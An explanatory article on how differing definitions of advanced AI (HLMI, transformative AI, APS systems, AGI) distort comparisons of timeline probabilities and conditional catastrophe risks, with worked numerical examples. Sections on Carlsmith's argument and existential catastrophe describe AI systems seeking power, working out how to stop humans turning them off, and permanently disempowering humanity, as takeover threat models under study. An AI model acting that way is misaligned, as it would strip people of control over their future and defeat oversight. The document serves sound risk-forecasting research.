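# How differing definitions of transformative AI distort comparisons of timeline and risk forecasts

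## What are the timeline part and the conditional part of a risk estimate?

Researchers, philosophers and forecasting groups have given very different estimates of the chance that AI will cause a disaster as large as human extinction. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median generalist gave 0.38%, according to Rose Hadshar's summary of the results. In 2023 the institute ran a smaller study with people from the two ends of the debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported final medians of 20% and 0.12% for the two groups, for existential catastrophe, a somewhat broader outcome than extinction.

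One way to make sense of such a gap is to split each estimate in two. Most people who worry about AI worry about systems far more capable than those of 2022, so their estimates depend on whether such systems arrive. The arrival of AI of a stated kind by a stated date is the defining event. The probability of that event is the timeline probability, and the probability of catastrophe given that the event happens is the conditional risk. Multiplying them gives the whole:

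risk by a date = timeline probability × conditional risk

Someone who gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and catastrophe a 4% chance if it does, should put the risk at 0.5 × 0.04, or 2%. This works only if "advanced AI" means the same thing in both estimates. It also leaves out the chance that AI causes a catastrophe even though advanced AI has not arrived.

Some estimates use a longer chain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The first is that it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capabilities that can plan and that understands its strategic position. Carlsmith gave this premise 65% and the whole chain about 5%, which implies a conditional risk of roughly 8%. That 8% combines the other five premises, which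 cover matters such as the incentives to deploy these systems and the difficulty of stopping them from seeking power. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall figure to more than 10%, but wrote that the main hope was to lay out the arguments for productive debate, not to push a specific number.

### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question has an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. The forecasting website Metaculus asks its users to write questions that leave little room for dispute about the answer. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant who can see the future should be able to give the question a definite answer. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because it gives no way to tell one type of AI goal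 from another. The guidelines also warn that the answer to a question of the form "will X occur?" often depends on how X is defined.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a difficult choice of X because the term has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows one way to handle this. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a standing panel whether AGI would exist by 2100, defining it roughly as AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as the same work done by people. The answer is yes if more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The median expert and the median generalist forecaster both gave 80%. Strictly speaking, then, the 80% is a forecast of how a panel will vote. A vote is a reasonable way to settle something that no statistical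 office measures, but it means that each forecaster also has to guess how colleagues will read the definition.

A conditional question adds an assumption, which also needs defining. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same panel estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert gave 10% assuming that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% assuming that it progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers. The slow-progress assumption covers only the years to 2030, and AI could still become very advanced in the seventy years after that, so the 2% is not the risk in a world without very advanced AI.

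### Superforecasters, domain experts and medians

Most of the forecasts in this debate come from domain experts and superforecasters. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with an economist who is a research director at the institute, describes both groups. Domain experts study and publish on a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war, or have a strong record of working on it in industry. Superforecasters are generalists whom Tetlock's earlier research identified because, over a year or two, they gave very accurate answers to short-run questions, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be.

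The 2022 tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the experts came from several fields, and the expert figures on AI risk are based on about 30 people.

It is hard to know which group to believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI researchers know the subject but haven't shown skill at forecasting, that superforecasters have shown that skill but don't know the subject, and that nobody has an empirical basis for weighting one group against the other. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers had become known by mid-2025, the two groups had done about equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Even if one group had done better, a good record on questions about the next three years wouldn't guarantee accuracy on questions about 2100.

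The published figures for a group are usually medians. To find a median, line up the forecasts from lowest to highest and take the middle one. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1%, while the average is above 9%. The difference is large in this field because a few people give very high numbers. (In the interview Karger speaks of forecasts "averaged" across the experts, but the figures are medians.)

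### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Forecasters also define the disaster differently. The tournament asked about two outcomes. Extinction meant that AI had wiped out humanity or cut the population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity had died within five years. The superforecasters' median for AI by 2100 was 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe, while the AI experts' median was 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe. The ratio between the groups also depends on the outcome, with the experts' median about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and between five and six times for catastrophe.

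The term "existential catastrophe" comes from philosophy, and such a catastrophe need not involve mass death. In *Existential Risk*, Nick Bostrom includes both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Carlsmith likewise writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and worries mainly that people will permanently lose power to AI systems they cannot control. The Forecasting Research Institute needed something closer to a measurable event for its 2023 study, so it counted extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", with thresholds for economic output and population.

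These outcomes overlap but are not the same. If AI systems took control for good while the economy boomed and several billion people lived on in comfort with no say over the future, Carlsmith would very likely call that an existential catastrophe. It would not meet the 2023 study's definition, and it would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe in the tournament. If AI helped someone start a pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity within two years, and civilisation then recovered, the tournament would count that as a catastrophe, but Bostrom's definition would not cover it. Hadshar gives a similar warning about the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known figure of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. Ord's outcome is broader than the tournament's and Ord's deadline is 2120, so the 10% is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

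### Why people want to know where optimism comes from

A risk estimate can be low because advanced AI is thought unlikely to arrive, or because it is thought unlikely to cause catastrophe if it does. For example, two optimists might both put the risk by 2100 at 0.5%. One gives advanced AI a 5% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, while the other gives it a 50% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. The first is a timeline sceptic, someone who thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive by the date in question, and mostly doubts that the danger will arise this century. The second thinks the danger may well arise but that people will probably cope with it.

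Suppose both learn that advanced AI is certain to arrive in time, and nothing else they believe changes. The first optimist's estimate rises from 0.5% to 10%, while the second's rises from 0.5% to only 1%. This difference is the main practical reason for separating the two parts. If optimists are mostly timeline sceptics, rapid progress in AI should by itself make them much more worried, and the finding that both groups underestimated progress after 2022 already counts against their position. If they mostly doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, rapid progress gives them little reason to raise their estimates.

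The two kinds of doubt also call for different arguments. Hadshar found that the tournament's discussions of AI centred on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause catastrophe or extinction. Those who doubted the timing said that scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models with more computing power and data, might stop holding, and that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Those who doubted the danger said that killing everyone would be very hard logistically, that millions of people live in very remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. A new result on a programming benchmark is relevant to the doubts about timing, but has almost no bearing on whether an AI system could kill people in remote places. Better evidence about whether developers can control their systems would barely change estimates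 of when advanced AI will arrive.

The distinction also matters for policy. Someone who expects serious danger from AI in 2150 can still want safety research and sensible rules, though less urgently, while someone who expects advanced AI to be harmless has much less reason to want them at any date.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. To find out why, the 2023 study tested whether the two camps misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or held different views of how the world works in general. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, instead divides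 each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones.

Definitional premises have their own category, which suggests that definitions are a source of difficulty. Karger told Rodriguez that "when you're starting with different definitions, disagreeing is really hard." He said the tournament's organisers had spent about six months writing detailed definitions for its questions, because "risk from AI" in the earlier literature could mean anything from mild annoyance to extinction.

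### Two people who agree and report different numbers

Suppose Ines and Tom picture the same hundred futures, all equally likely. In 80 of them, AI can do most office work by 2100. In 40 of those 80, machines can also do every other job by then. AI causes a catastrophe in 4 of those 40 and in no other future. Ines and Tom differ only in what they call "AGI". Ines uses the term for AI that can do most office work, and Tom uses it only for machines that can do every job.

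| | What "AGI" means | Timeline probability | Conditional risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | AI can do most office work | 80% | 4 in 80, or 5% | 4% |
| Tom | Machines can do every job | 40% | 4 in 40, or 10% | 4% |

Tom and Ines hold exactly the same beliefs, but someone who saw only their answers about "AGI" would take Tom for a timeline sceptic who is unusually afraid of AGI, and Ines for someone who expects it and is fairly relaxed. Combining one person's timeline probability with the other's conditional risk is a worse mistake, because it gives a total risk that neither of them believes in. Multiplying Ines's 80% by Tom's 10% gives 8%, twice the 4% they both believe, and multiplying Tom's 40% by Ines's 5% gives 2%, half of it.

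Real comparisons have the same problem. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) sorts timeline estimates into two columns, one for high-level machine intelligence or AGI and one for artificial superintelligence or transformative AI. It then lists 18% and 5% from two expert surveys alongside Ord's 10% as estimates of how likely superintelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe. But Ord's figure is an unconditional risk for the whole century, which already accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives.

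80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from a careers organisation, sets the tournament's extinction figures of 3% and 0.38% beside the statement that "both groups" gave around 90% to "powerful AI" by 2100. The 90% comes from the 2023 study, which had 22 participants and its own definition of powerful AI, so the extinction and timeline figures come from different groups of people who answered different questions. Dividing 0.38% by 90% to get a conditional risk of about 0.4% is therefore no evidence that doubt about timelines explains almost none of the superforecasters' optimism, although it may explain very little.

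## What do the main terms for advanced AI mean in forecasting questions?

Ines and Tom differed only over how many jobs a machine must be able to do before it counts as AGI, but the definitions in real forecasting questions differ in more ways. Some depend on what AI can do, and others on how it has changed the world. Physical skills, such as fitting a kitchen, matter a great deal under some definitions and not at all under others. A few definitions include a price, and only Carlsmith's requires AI that makes plans.

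### Machines that can do every task or every job

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. Some respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, uses the same definition, so the answers from the two years at least concern the same event.

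The 2023 respondents were also told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore arrive while every hospital and building site still employs people, and it might not require anyone to have built the machines. For the narrower tasks in the same survey, such as folding laundry, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

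Other respondents answered a question about full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about juries and feasibility applied here too, and the wording explicitly requires only that the machines "could be built". Before giving a date, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues meant both questions, one about tasks and the other about occupations, to capture the same broad idea of AI that outperforms people across all activities.

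The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises and about AGI, which it defined as a program that does any human job for $25 an hour or less, or about $50,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. A fixed price is easy to understand, but the questions ran to 2100, and forecasters had to decide for themselves whether to allow for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, $25 in 2100 will buy what less than $4 bought in 2023.

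After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute sent its participants a follow-up survey with a looser definition of AGI. According to Hadshar, the survey counted AGI as having arrived if inexpensive AI could completely replace human workers, or if AI transformed the world just as profoundly, "in economic terms or otherwise". Under the second condition, AI that changed the world that much would count even if it completely replaced no one.

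### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder of much of the research on AI risk. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined it there as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, quoted by Hadshar, defines it for software as a program or collection of programs with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution".

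Neither wording makes clear which date to forecast. Suppose a company releases a system in 2035 that transforms the world economy over the following twenty years. A forecaster could date the arrival of transformative AI to the release, or to the point in the 2040s or 2050s when the change had clearly become as large as the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra's own model instead forecasts when somebody will be able to afford the computing power to train a transformative system, using the human brain as a guide to how much that would take. Cotra thought the result would be too early in the short run, because data, testing and regulation could cause delays even once the computing power was affordable, and too late in the long run, because researchers might find an entirely different route. She was willing to treat it as a rough timeline for transformative AI between about ten and fifty years ahead.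 Hadshar fed some of the superforecasters' answers into this model, so the rows labelled as transformative AI in the resulting tables are forecasts of when the computing power becomes affordable. Epoch AI, a research institute, has used "transformative AI" to mean human-level performance on a "transformative task", which defines it by capability, not impact.

The tournament's follow-up survey replaced all of this with a numerical threshold, defining transformative AI as inflation-adjusted world output in some year that "exceeds 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years. The comparison with the highest earlier year stops an ordinary recovery from counting. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 96, it would have grown by 20% in a year but would still be below its old peak.

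This is much easier to check than a second Industrial Revolution, but it doesn't require AI, so a sudden abundance of cheap energy would satisfy it if it raised output enough. It also measures something different from what Karnofsky and Cotra had in mind, since the Industrial Revolution changed the world without any year of growth close to 15%.

### APS systems

Carlsmith's APS systems need three properties, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* spells out each of them.

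A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system can consist of many smaller systems, but together they should come close to fully automating the tasks.

Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, also qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request qualifies only if it produces the plan as a means to some objective.

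A system has strategic awareness if it plans using a model of the world broad enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. As a loose test, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it models only the game of Go.

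Carlsmith chose these properties because the argument about power-seeking needs them. An AI system that doesn't make plans has no reason to seek power as a means to an end, and one without strategic awareness couldn't work out how power would help. The capability threshold is deliberately low, and some APS systems might not be very threatening even in large numbers. Carlsmith says the threshold leans towards what is necessary for danger rather than what is sufficient, and doubts that any threshold is both. The first premise covers only whether building such systems will be feasible, and a later premise covers the incentives to build them.

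Carlsmith's preferred precise threshold for advanced AI is the one in the AI Impacts surveys, which is roughly when machines can do any task better and more cheaply than people. The report doesn't use this threshold because AI could become dangerous before reaching it. It also avoids "AGI", which some people use for human-level AI and others for a human-like ability to learn. Carlsmith adds that the term sometimes means little more than "the big AI thing".

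### Tests, verdicts and power

The 2022 tournament had two questions on the arrival of advanced AI, settled in very different ways. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. As with the 2026 panel's vote, forecasters had to predict a judgment as well as the technology, but the judgment was one person's.

The other was the date of "advanced AI", which Hadshar reports in full. A single unified system had to meet four criteria:

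- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation.
- It is highly competent at answering questions across many fields of expertise.
- It is highly competent on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.
- It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than about 100 hours of play.

Someone also had to have trained and tested the system, and the public had to know about it. Metaculus has two similar questions, one on "weakly general" AI and one on general AI, and resolves both with a short list of tests. The forecasting group Samotsvety used a single, harder test for AGI, in which the AI has to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics.

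In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked their two camps about "powerful AI", meaning "AI that exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in >95% of economically relevant domains". They also asked each participant for the year, if any, in which they expected to agree that AI "has displaced humans as the primary force" deciding what happens in the future. The statement makes this less vague by requiring that AI outmatch humans by at least as much as humans outmatched other species in 2023. The researchers noted that not everyone would think this a bad outcome, since a participant could picture a world that AI systems run very well on our behalf.

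The table compares the definitions. It includes the one that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used in 2026.

| Term | Capability or impact | Physical work | Cost limit | Must it plan? | Feasible, built or in use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Capability | Included | Cheaper than human workers | No | Feasible | No judge |
| Full automation of labour | Capability | Included | Cheaper than human workers | No | Feasible | No judge |
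| AGI (Good Judgment) | Capability | Included, read literally | $25 an hour | No | Built | No judge in the definition |
| AGI (tournament follow-up) | Either | Included, unless AI transforms the world some other way | "Cheap" | No | Built, or in use | No judge |
| AGI (2026 panel) | Capability | Excluded | Five times the human cost | No | Built | Vote of the panel |
| Transformative AI (Industrial Revolution) | Impact | Not needed | None | No | In use | No judge |
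| Transformative AI (growth above 15%) | Impact | Not needed | None | No | In use, though AI need not be the cause | Economic statistics |
| APS systems | Capability | Not needed | Affordable to build | Yes, with strategic awareness | Feasible | No judge |
| AGI (Bostrom) | Up to Bostrom | Up to Bostrom | Up to Bostrom | Up to Bostrom | Up to Bostrom | Nick Bostrom |
| Advanced AI (four tests) | Capability | Not needed | None | Only as far as the game requires | Built and publicly known | Test results |
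| Powerful AI | Capability | Excluded | None | No | Built | No judge |
| AI displaces humans | Impact | Not needed | None | No | In use | Each forecaster |

### Which events entail which others

An event cannot be more probable than another event that it requires. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2060 should therefore give at least 50% to everything that HLMI by 2060 entails. But fewer such entailments hold between the main terms for advanced AI than their similar names suggest.

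HLMI seems to entail full automation of labour. A job is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say that HLMI either implies full automation has already arrived or suggests it is close. Yet their respondents forecast full automation more than sixty years after HLMI. Some may have pictured physical work when thinking about jobs but not when thinking about tasks, or taken "automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced their staff. If so, they were forecasting events that the written definitions don't describe.

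Neither HLMI nor Good Judgment's AGI entails the other, because their price conditions differ. If a surgeon costs $250 an hour and a machine does the same work better for $100, the machine passes the HLMI test for that job but fails the $25 test. If a garment worker earns $2 an hour and a machine does equally good work for $20, the machine passes the $25 test but fails the HLMI test, since it is neither better nor cheaper than the worker. In practice, though, a world that has one is likely to be near the other.

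HLMI in the survey's sense usually implies powerful AI, because machines that are better than humans at every task are also better in more than 95% of cognitive domains. The exception arises because HLMI only has to be feasible, while powerful AI has to be built. If governments banned such machines just before anyone could make them, HLMI could arrive on schedule and powerful AI might never exist. Powerful AI clearly does not imply HLMI, since it might be very bad at plumbing, cost more than the people it outperforms, and do worse than humans in one out of every 25 economically relevant domains.

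Cotra noted, in a passage that Hadshar quotes, that HLMI "is a stronger condition than transformative AI", because machines that "merely complement human workers" can be transformative. For example, AI that doubled the output of every scientist and engineer might well have an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution while leaving most people in their jobs. So transformative AI could arrive without HLMI. The reverse is also possible, because HLMI requires only that the machines be feasible, and they have to be used to have an impact. Cotra's remark is right about the level of capability involved, but a forecaster who expects heavy regulation could reasonably think HLMI more likely than transformative AI by a given date.

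AI can also meet one definition of transformative AI without meeting the other. A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could be spread over forty years without any year of 15% growth. And as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out, AI could disempower humanity without the economy growing at any particular rate. AI that disempowered humanity, or displaced humans as the main force in the world, would still be transformative under the Industrial Revolution definition, because either change would be at least as big as the arrival of factories and railways. Carlsmith objects to using that definition in a risk estimate because such a transformation is the result to be forecast, not its cause. Powerful AI doesn't entail displacement, and the sceptics in the 2023 study expected the two events to be centuries apart.

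APS systems don't entail HLMI. A system that surpassed the best humans at hacking, persuasion and military strategy could qualify without being able to look after a toddler. It is less clear whether HLMI entails APS systems. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a heavily automated economy might do without planning and strategic awareness. Translating text or classifying proteins doesn't seem to need either, and the same may be true of most of the important tasks. Specialised machines, like specialised factory workers, may have less use for a broad picture of the world. Companies might also avoid these properties because they are risky or because systems with them might deserve moral concern. An economy could thus replace all its workers with thousands of narrow systems that have no model of what gaining power over people would involve.

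HLMI doesn't logically entail that APS systems are feasible, but there are good reasons to expect that they would be. "Every task" includes running a company and negotiating a treaty, and it is hard to see how a machine could do those better than people without making plans or understanding power. Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be very useful, and thinks the most efficient way to train a capable system may produce them anyway. Carlsmith's premise also concerns only what it is feasible to build, and once machines can do every task, building one with strategic awareness is probably feasible too. Someone who thought HLMI much more likely than the feasibility of APS systems would therefore need to explain why.

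A system could pass all four tests in the four-test question and still be unable to hold down an office job for a month, because none of the tests involves working for weeks on end. HLMI could also arrive without any system passing all four, because the tests require one unified system, while HLMI could consist of many separate machines. Bostrom's verdict neither entails nor follows from any of the other events, although it would presumably correlate with most of them.

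### What people mean by AGI in 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

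Whether AGI already exists depends on which definition a listener uses. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes "general" literally and says that the first large language models qualified because, though barely articulate, they could be asked to do almost anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at one thing. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about every benchmark result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

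The co-founders of Google DeepMind have been more explicit, and they set different thresholds. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's scale. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg expected full AGI to come three to six years after minimal AGI, so a headline that omits "minimal" or "full" can shift the apparent forecast by that much.

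Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" only for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is close to the top of Legg's scale. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports a proposed "Einstein Test" that checks whether an AI given only what was known in 1911 can derive general relativity. Hardly anyone could pass that test, so a forecast of AGI in Hassabis's sense within three years is bolder than a forecast of minimal AGI in the same period.

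Legg is also associated with the more demanding definition of AGI. In September 2026 he launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Hassabis and James Manyika. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg told the *Financial Times* around the same time that it was too early to say AGI had arrived, but that doesn't settle whether minimal AGI had arrived.

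None of these definitions includes physical work, a price or any effect on the economy. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on Hassabis's forecasts, Hassabis said in an earlier talk at Stanford that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. That impact would far exceed Cotra's threshold for transformative AI, but it is a prediction about AGI, not part of his definition of it.

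### Which of these events had happened by December 2026?

The events in the more demanding definitions had not happened. World output had never grown by 15% in a year, AI had not displaced humans as the main force in the world, and HLMI had not arrived. According to the DeepMind Institute's essay, current systems still fail at some basic tasks. A single such failure rules out HLMI if no lab could soon fix it.

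However, AI achieved some of the tasks in the AI Impacts survey much earlier than forecast. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about three years after the survey. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, which AGI Society relays, an internal model generated the proposed proof and GPT-6 Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The same respondents expected AI to need 17 years to wire a new house,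 and the Riemann proof does not show that this forecast was wrong.

The evidence is patchier on the test-based questions. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 social media post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, saying that AI had met three of the four conditions for Metaculus's "weakly general" AI and that only an Atari game remained. This second-hand report credits the three successes to three different models, so it wouldn't settle the tournament's question, which required one system to meet every condition. By the autumn of 2026, the best models could probably meet the tournament's criteria on expert questions and programming with little difficulty. The two-hour Turing test and the Atari game are different because somebody has to run those trials under the stated conditions.

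Even with a published score, people can disagree about how a forecasting question should resolve. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone writing a question that required 90% on this benchmark would have had to specify which set-up counted.

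Powerful AI is difficult to score because nobody keeps an agreed list of economically relevant domains. A few failures at basic tasks rule out HLMI but not powerful AI, because the definition of powerful AI allows humans to still do as well or better in almost 5% of domains.

AI systems look close to having two of the three properties that define APS systems. Carlsmith already counted AlphaGo as an agentic planner, and an AI that does well on ARC-AGI-3 has to model its surroundings and plan within them. The mathematical results are a strong sign of advanced capability in one kind of scientific research, though not of full automation, since VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Strategic awareness is the hardest property to judge from outside. A chatbot can sensibly describe what would happen if it tried to prevent a shutdown, but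 that doesn't show that it uses this knowledge when it plans, as Carlsmith's definition requires.

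## When can a timeline probability be multiplied by a conditional risk?

Multiplying a timeline probability by a conditional risk gives the whole risk only if AI cannot cause a catastrophe without the defining event. The full formula adds the futures in which the event doesn't happen:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C|E) + P(not E) × P(C|not E)

C is an AI-caused catastrophe by a given date, E is the defining event, and P(C|E) is the probability of C given E. Every future with a catastrophe either includes the event or doesn't, so P(C) is the sum of the probabilities of "C with E" and "C without E". The multiplication rule turns each of these into a product, which gives P(C) = P(E) × P(C|E) + P(not E) × P(C|not E). Figueroa-O'Farrill (2012) derives this formula the same way in *mi4a (Probability) Lecture 4* and calls it the partition rule.

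P(E) is the timeline probability and P(C|E) is the conditional risk. The second product, P(not E) × P(C|not E), is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe without E occurring. It was zero for Ines and Tom because AI caused a catastrophe only in futures that met both of their definitions of AGI.

### Three definitions and one set of beliefs

Suppose Lena puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.4% and Hugo puts it at 12%. Both also give probabilities for three events by 2100:

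- AI can do most office work.
- Machines can do every job, including office work.
- Machines can do every job and have replaced nearly all human workers.

Each event requires the one above it. Suppose both are sure that AI will cause a catastrophe only in futures where machines have replaced nearly all workers, so the risk outside each event is zero. Each conditional risk is then the total risk divided by the timeline probability. For example, Lena's total risk of 0.4% divided by her timeline probability of 40% gives a conditional risk of 1%.

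| Event by 2100 | Lena's timeline probability | Lena's conditional risk | Hugo's timeline probability | Hugo's conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 90% | 0.44% | 95% | 12.6% |
| Machines can do every job | 40% | 1% | 80% | 15% |
| Machines have replaced nearly all workers | 4% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

In every row, Lena's two numbers multiply to 0.4% and Hugo's to 12%, so neither becomes more worried down the table. Their conditional risks rise because the same catastrophes make up a larger share of a smaller set of futures.

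If a survey asked only about office work, Lena and Hugo would seem to agree about timing and to differ almost thirtyfold about the danger. If it asked only about the replacement of workers, they would differ fifteenfold about timing and only twofold about the danger. Lena therefore looks like a timeline sceptic only under the second definition, and how much of the gap between them is due to timelines rather than danger depends on which definition is used.

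A reader might find Lena's 90% in one article and her 10% in another, with both articles calling the event "AGI". Multiplying them gives a risk of 9%, which is 22.5 times the 0.4% she believes. The result is too high because the 90% is her probability for office work, while the 10% is her 0.4% risk divided by her 4% probability for the replacement of workers. The opposite mistake, multiplying that 4% by her 0.44% conditional risk for office work, gives about 0.018%, which is too low by the same factor.

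The size of this crossing error depends only on the ratio between the two timeline probabilities. For Hugo the ratio is 95/60, so multiplying his 95% by his 20% gives 19%, which is only about 1.6 times the correct 12%. The error is small for someone who thinks the weaker event will probably lead to the stronger one, but large for someone who, like Lena, expects impressive AI this century but doubts that it will take over the economy.

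The error can therefore also distort a comparison between two people. Lena's and Hugo's risk estimates actually differ by a factor of thirty. Multiplying the weakest event's timeline probability by the strongest event's conditional risk would give 9% for Lena and 19% for Hugo, which would suggest that they roughly agree. Multiplying the strongest event's timeline probability by the weakest event's conditional risk would give 0.018% and 7.6%, which differ by a factor of more than 400.

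### Catastrophes without the event

Omar also puts the total risk at 0.4% and the chance that machines replace nearly all workers at 4%, but his conditional risk is 5%, not 10%. Multiplying 4% by 5% gives 0.2%, only half of his total. The other half comes from futures in which machines have not replaced nearly all workers. He might worry that someone will use a much more limited AI system to design a pathogen. He gives catastrophe only about a 0.21% chance in those futures, but they have a 96% chance of happening, so they add another 0.2%.

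A reader who knew only Omar's 0.4% and 4% might divide the first by the second and get a conditional risk of 10%, twice the real figure. That reader would then overestimate how much Omar should change his risk estimate in response to news about timelines. If Omar learned that machines were certain to replace nearly all workers by 2100, his estimate should rise to 5%. If he learned that they certainly wouldn't, it should fall only to 0.21%, whereas Lena's would fall to zero.

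The more demanding the definition, the more of the risk can come from catastrophes that happen without the defined event. A weaker definition covers more of these catastrophes, but its conditional risk is less informative about any particular kind of AI. Lena's 0.44% for office work is an average over futures in which AI is a good clerical assistant and futures in which it has replaced almost everyone, which she regards as very different situations.

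Sometimes the catastrophe would prevent the event. If an AI-assisted attack in 2040 killed a large part of humanity, AI research might stop and machines might never be able to do every job. The AI Impacts survey excluded many such futures from its HLMI question by telling respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The resulting timeline probabilities are therefore conditional on that assumption. A respondent who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 under the assumption, and who saw a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule it out, should give it only 45% overall.

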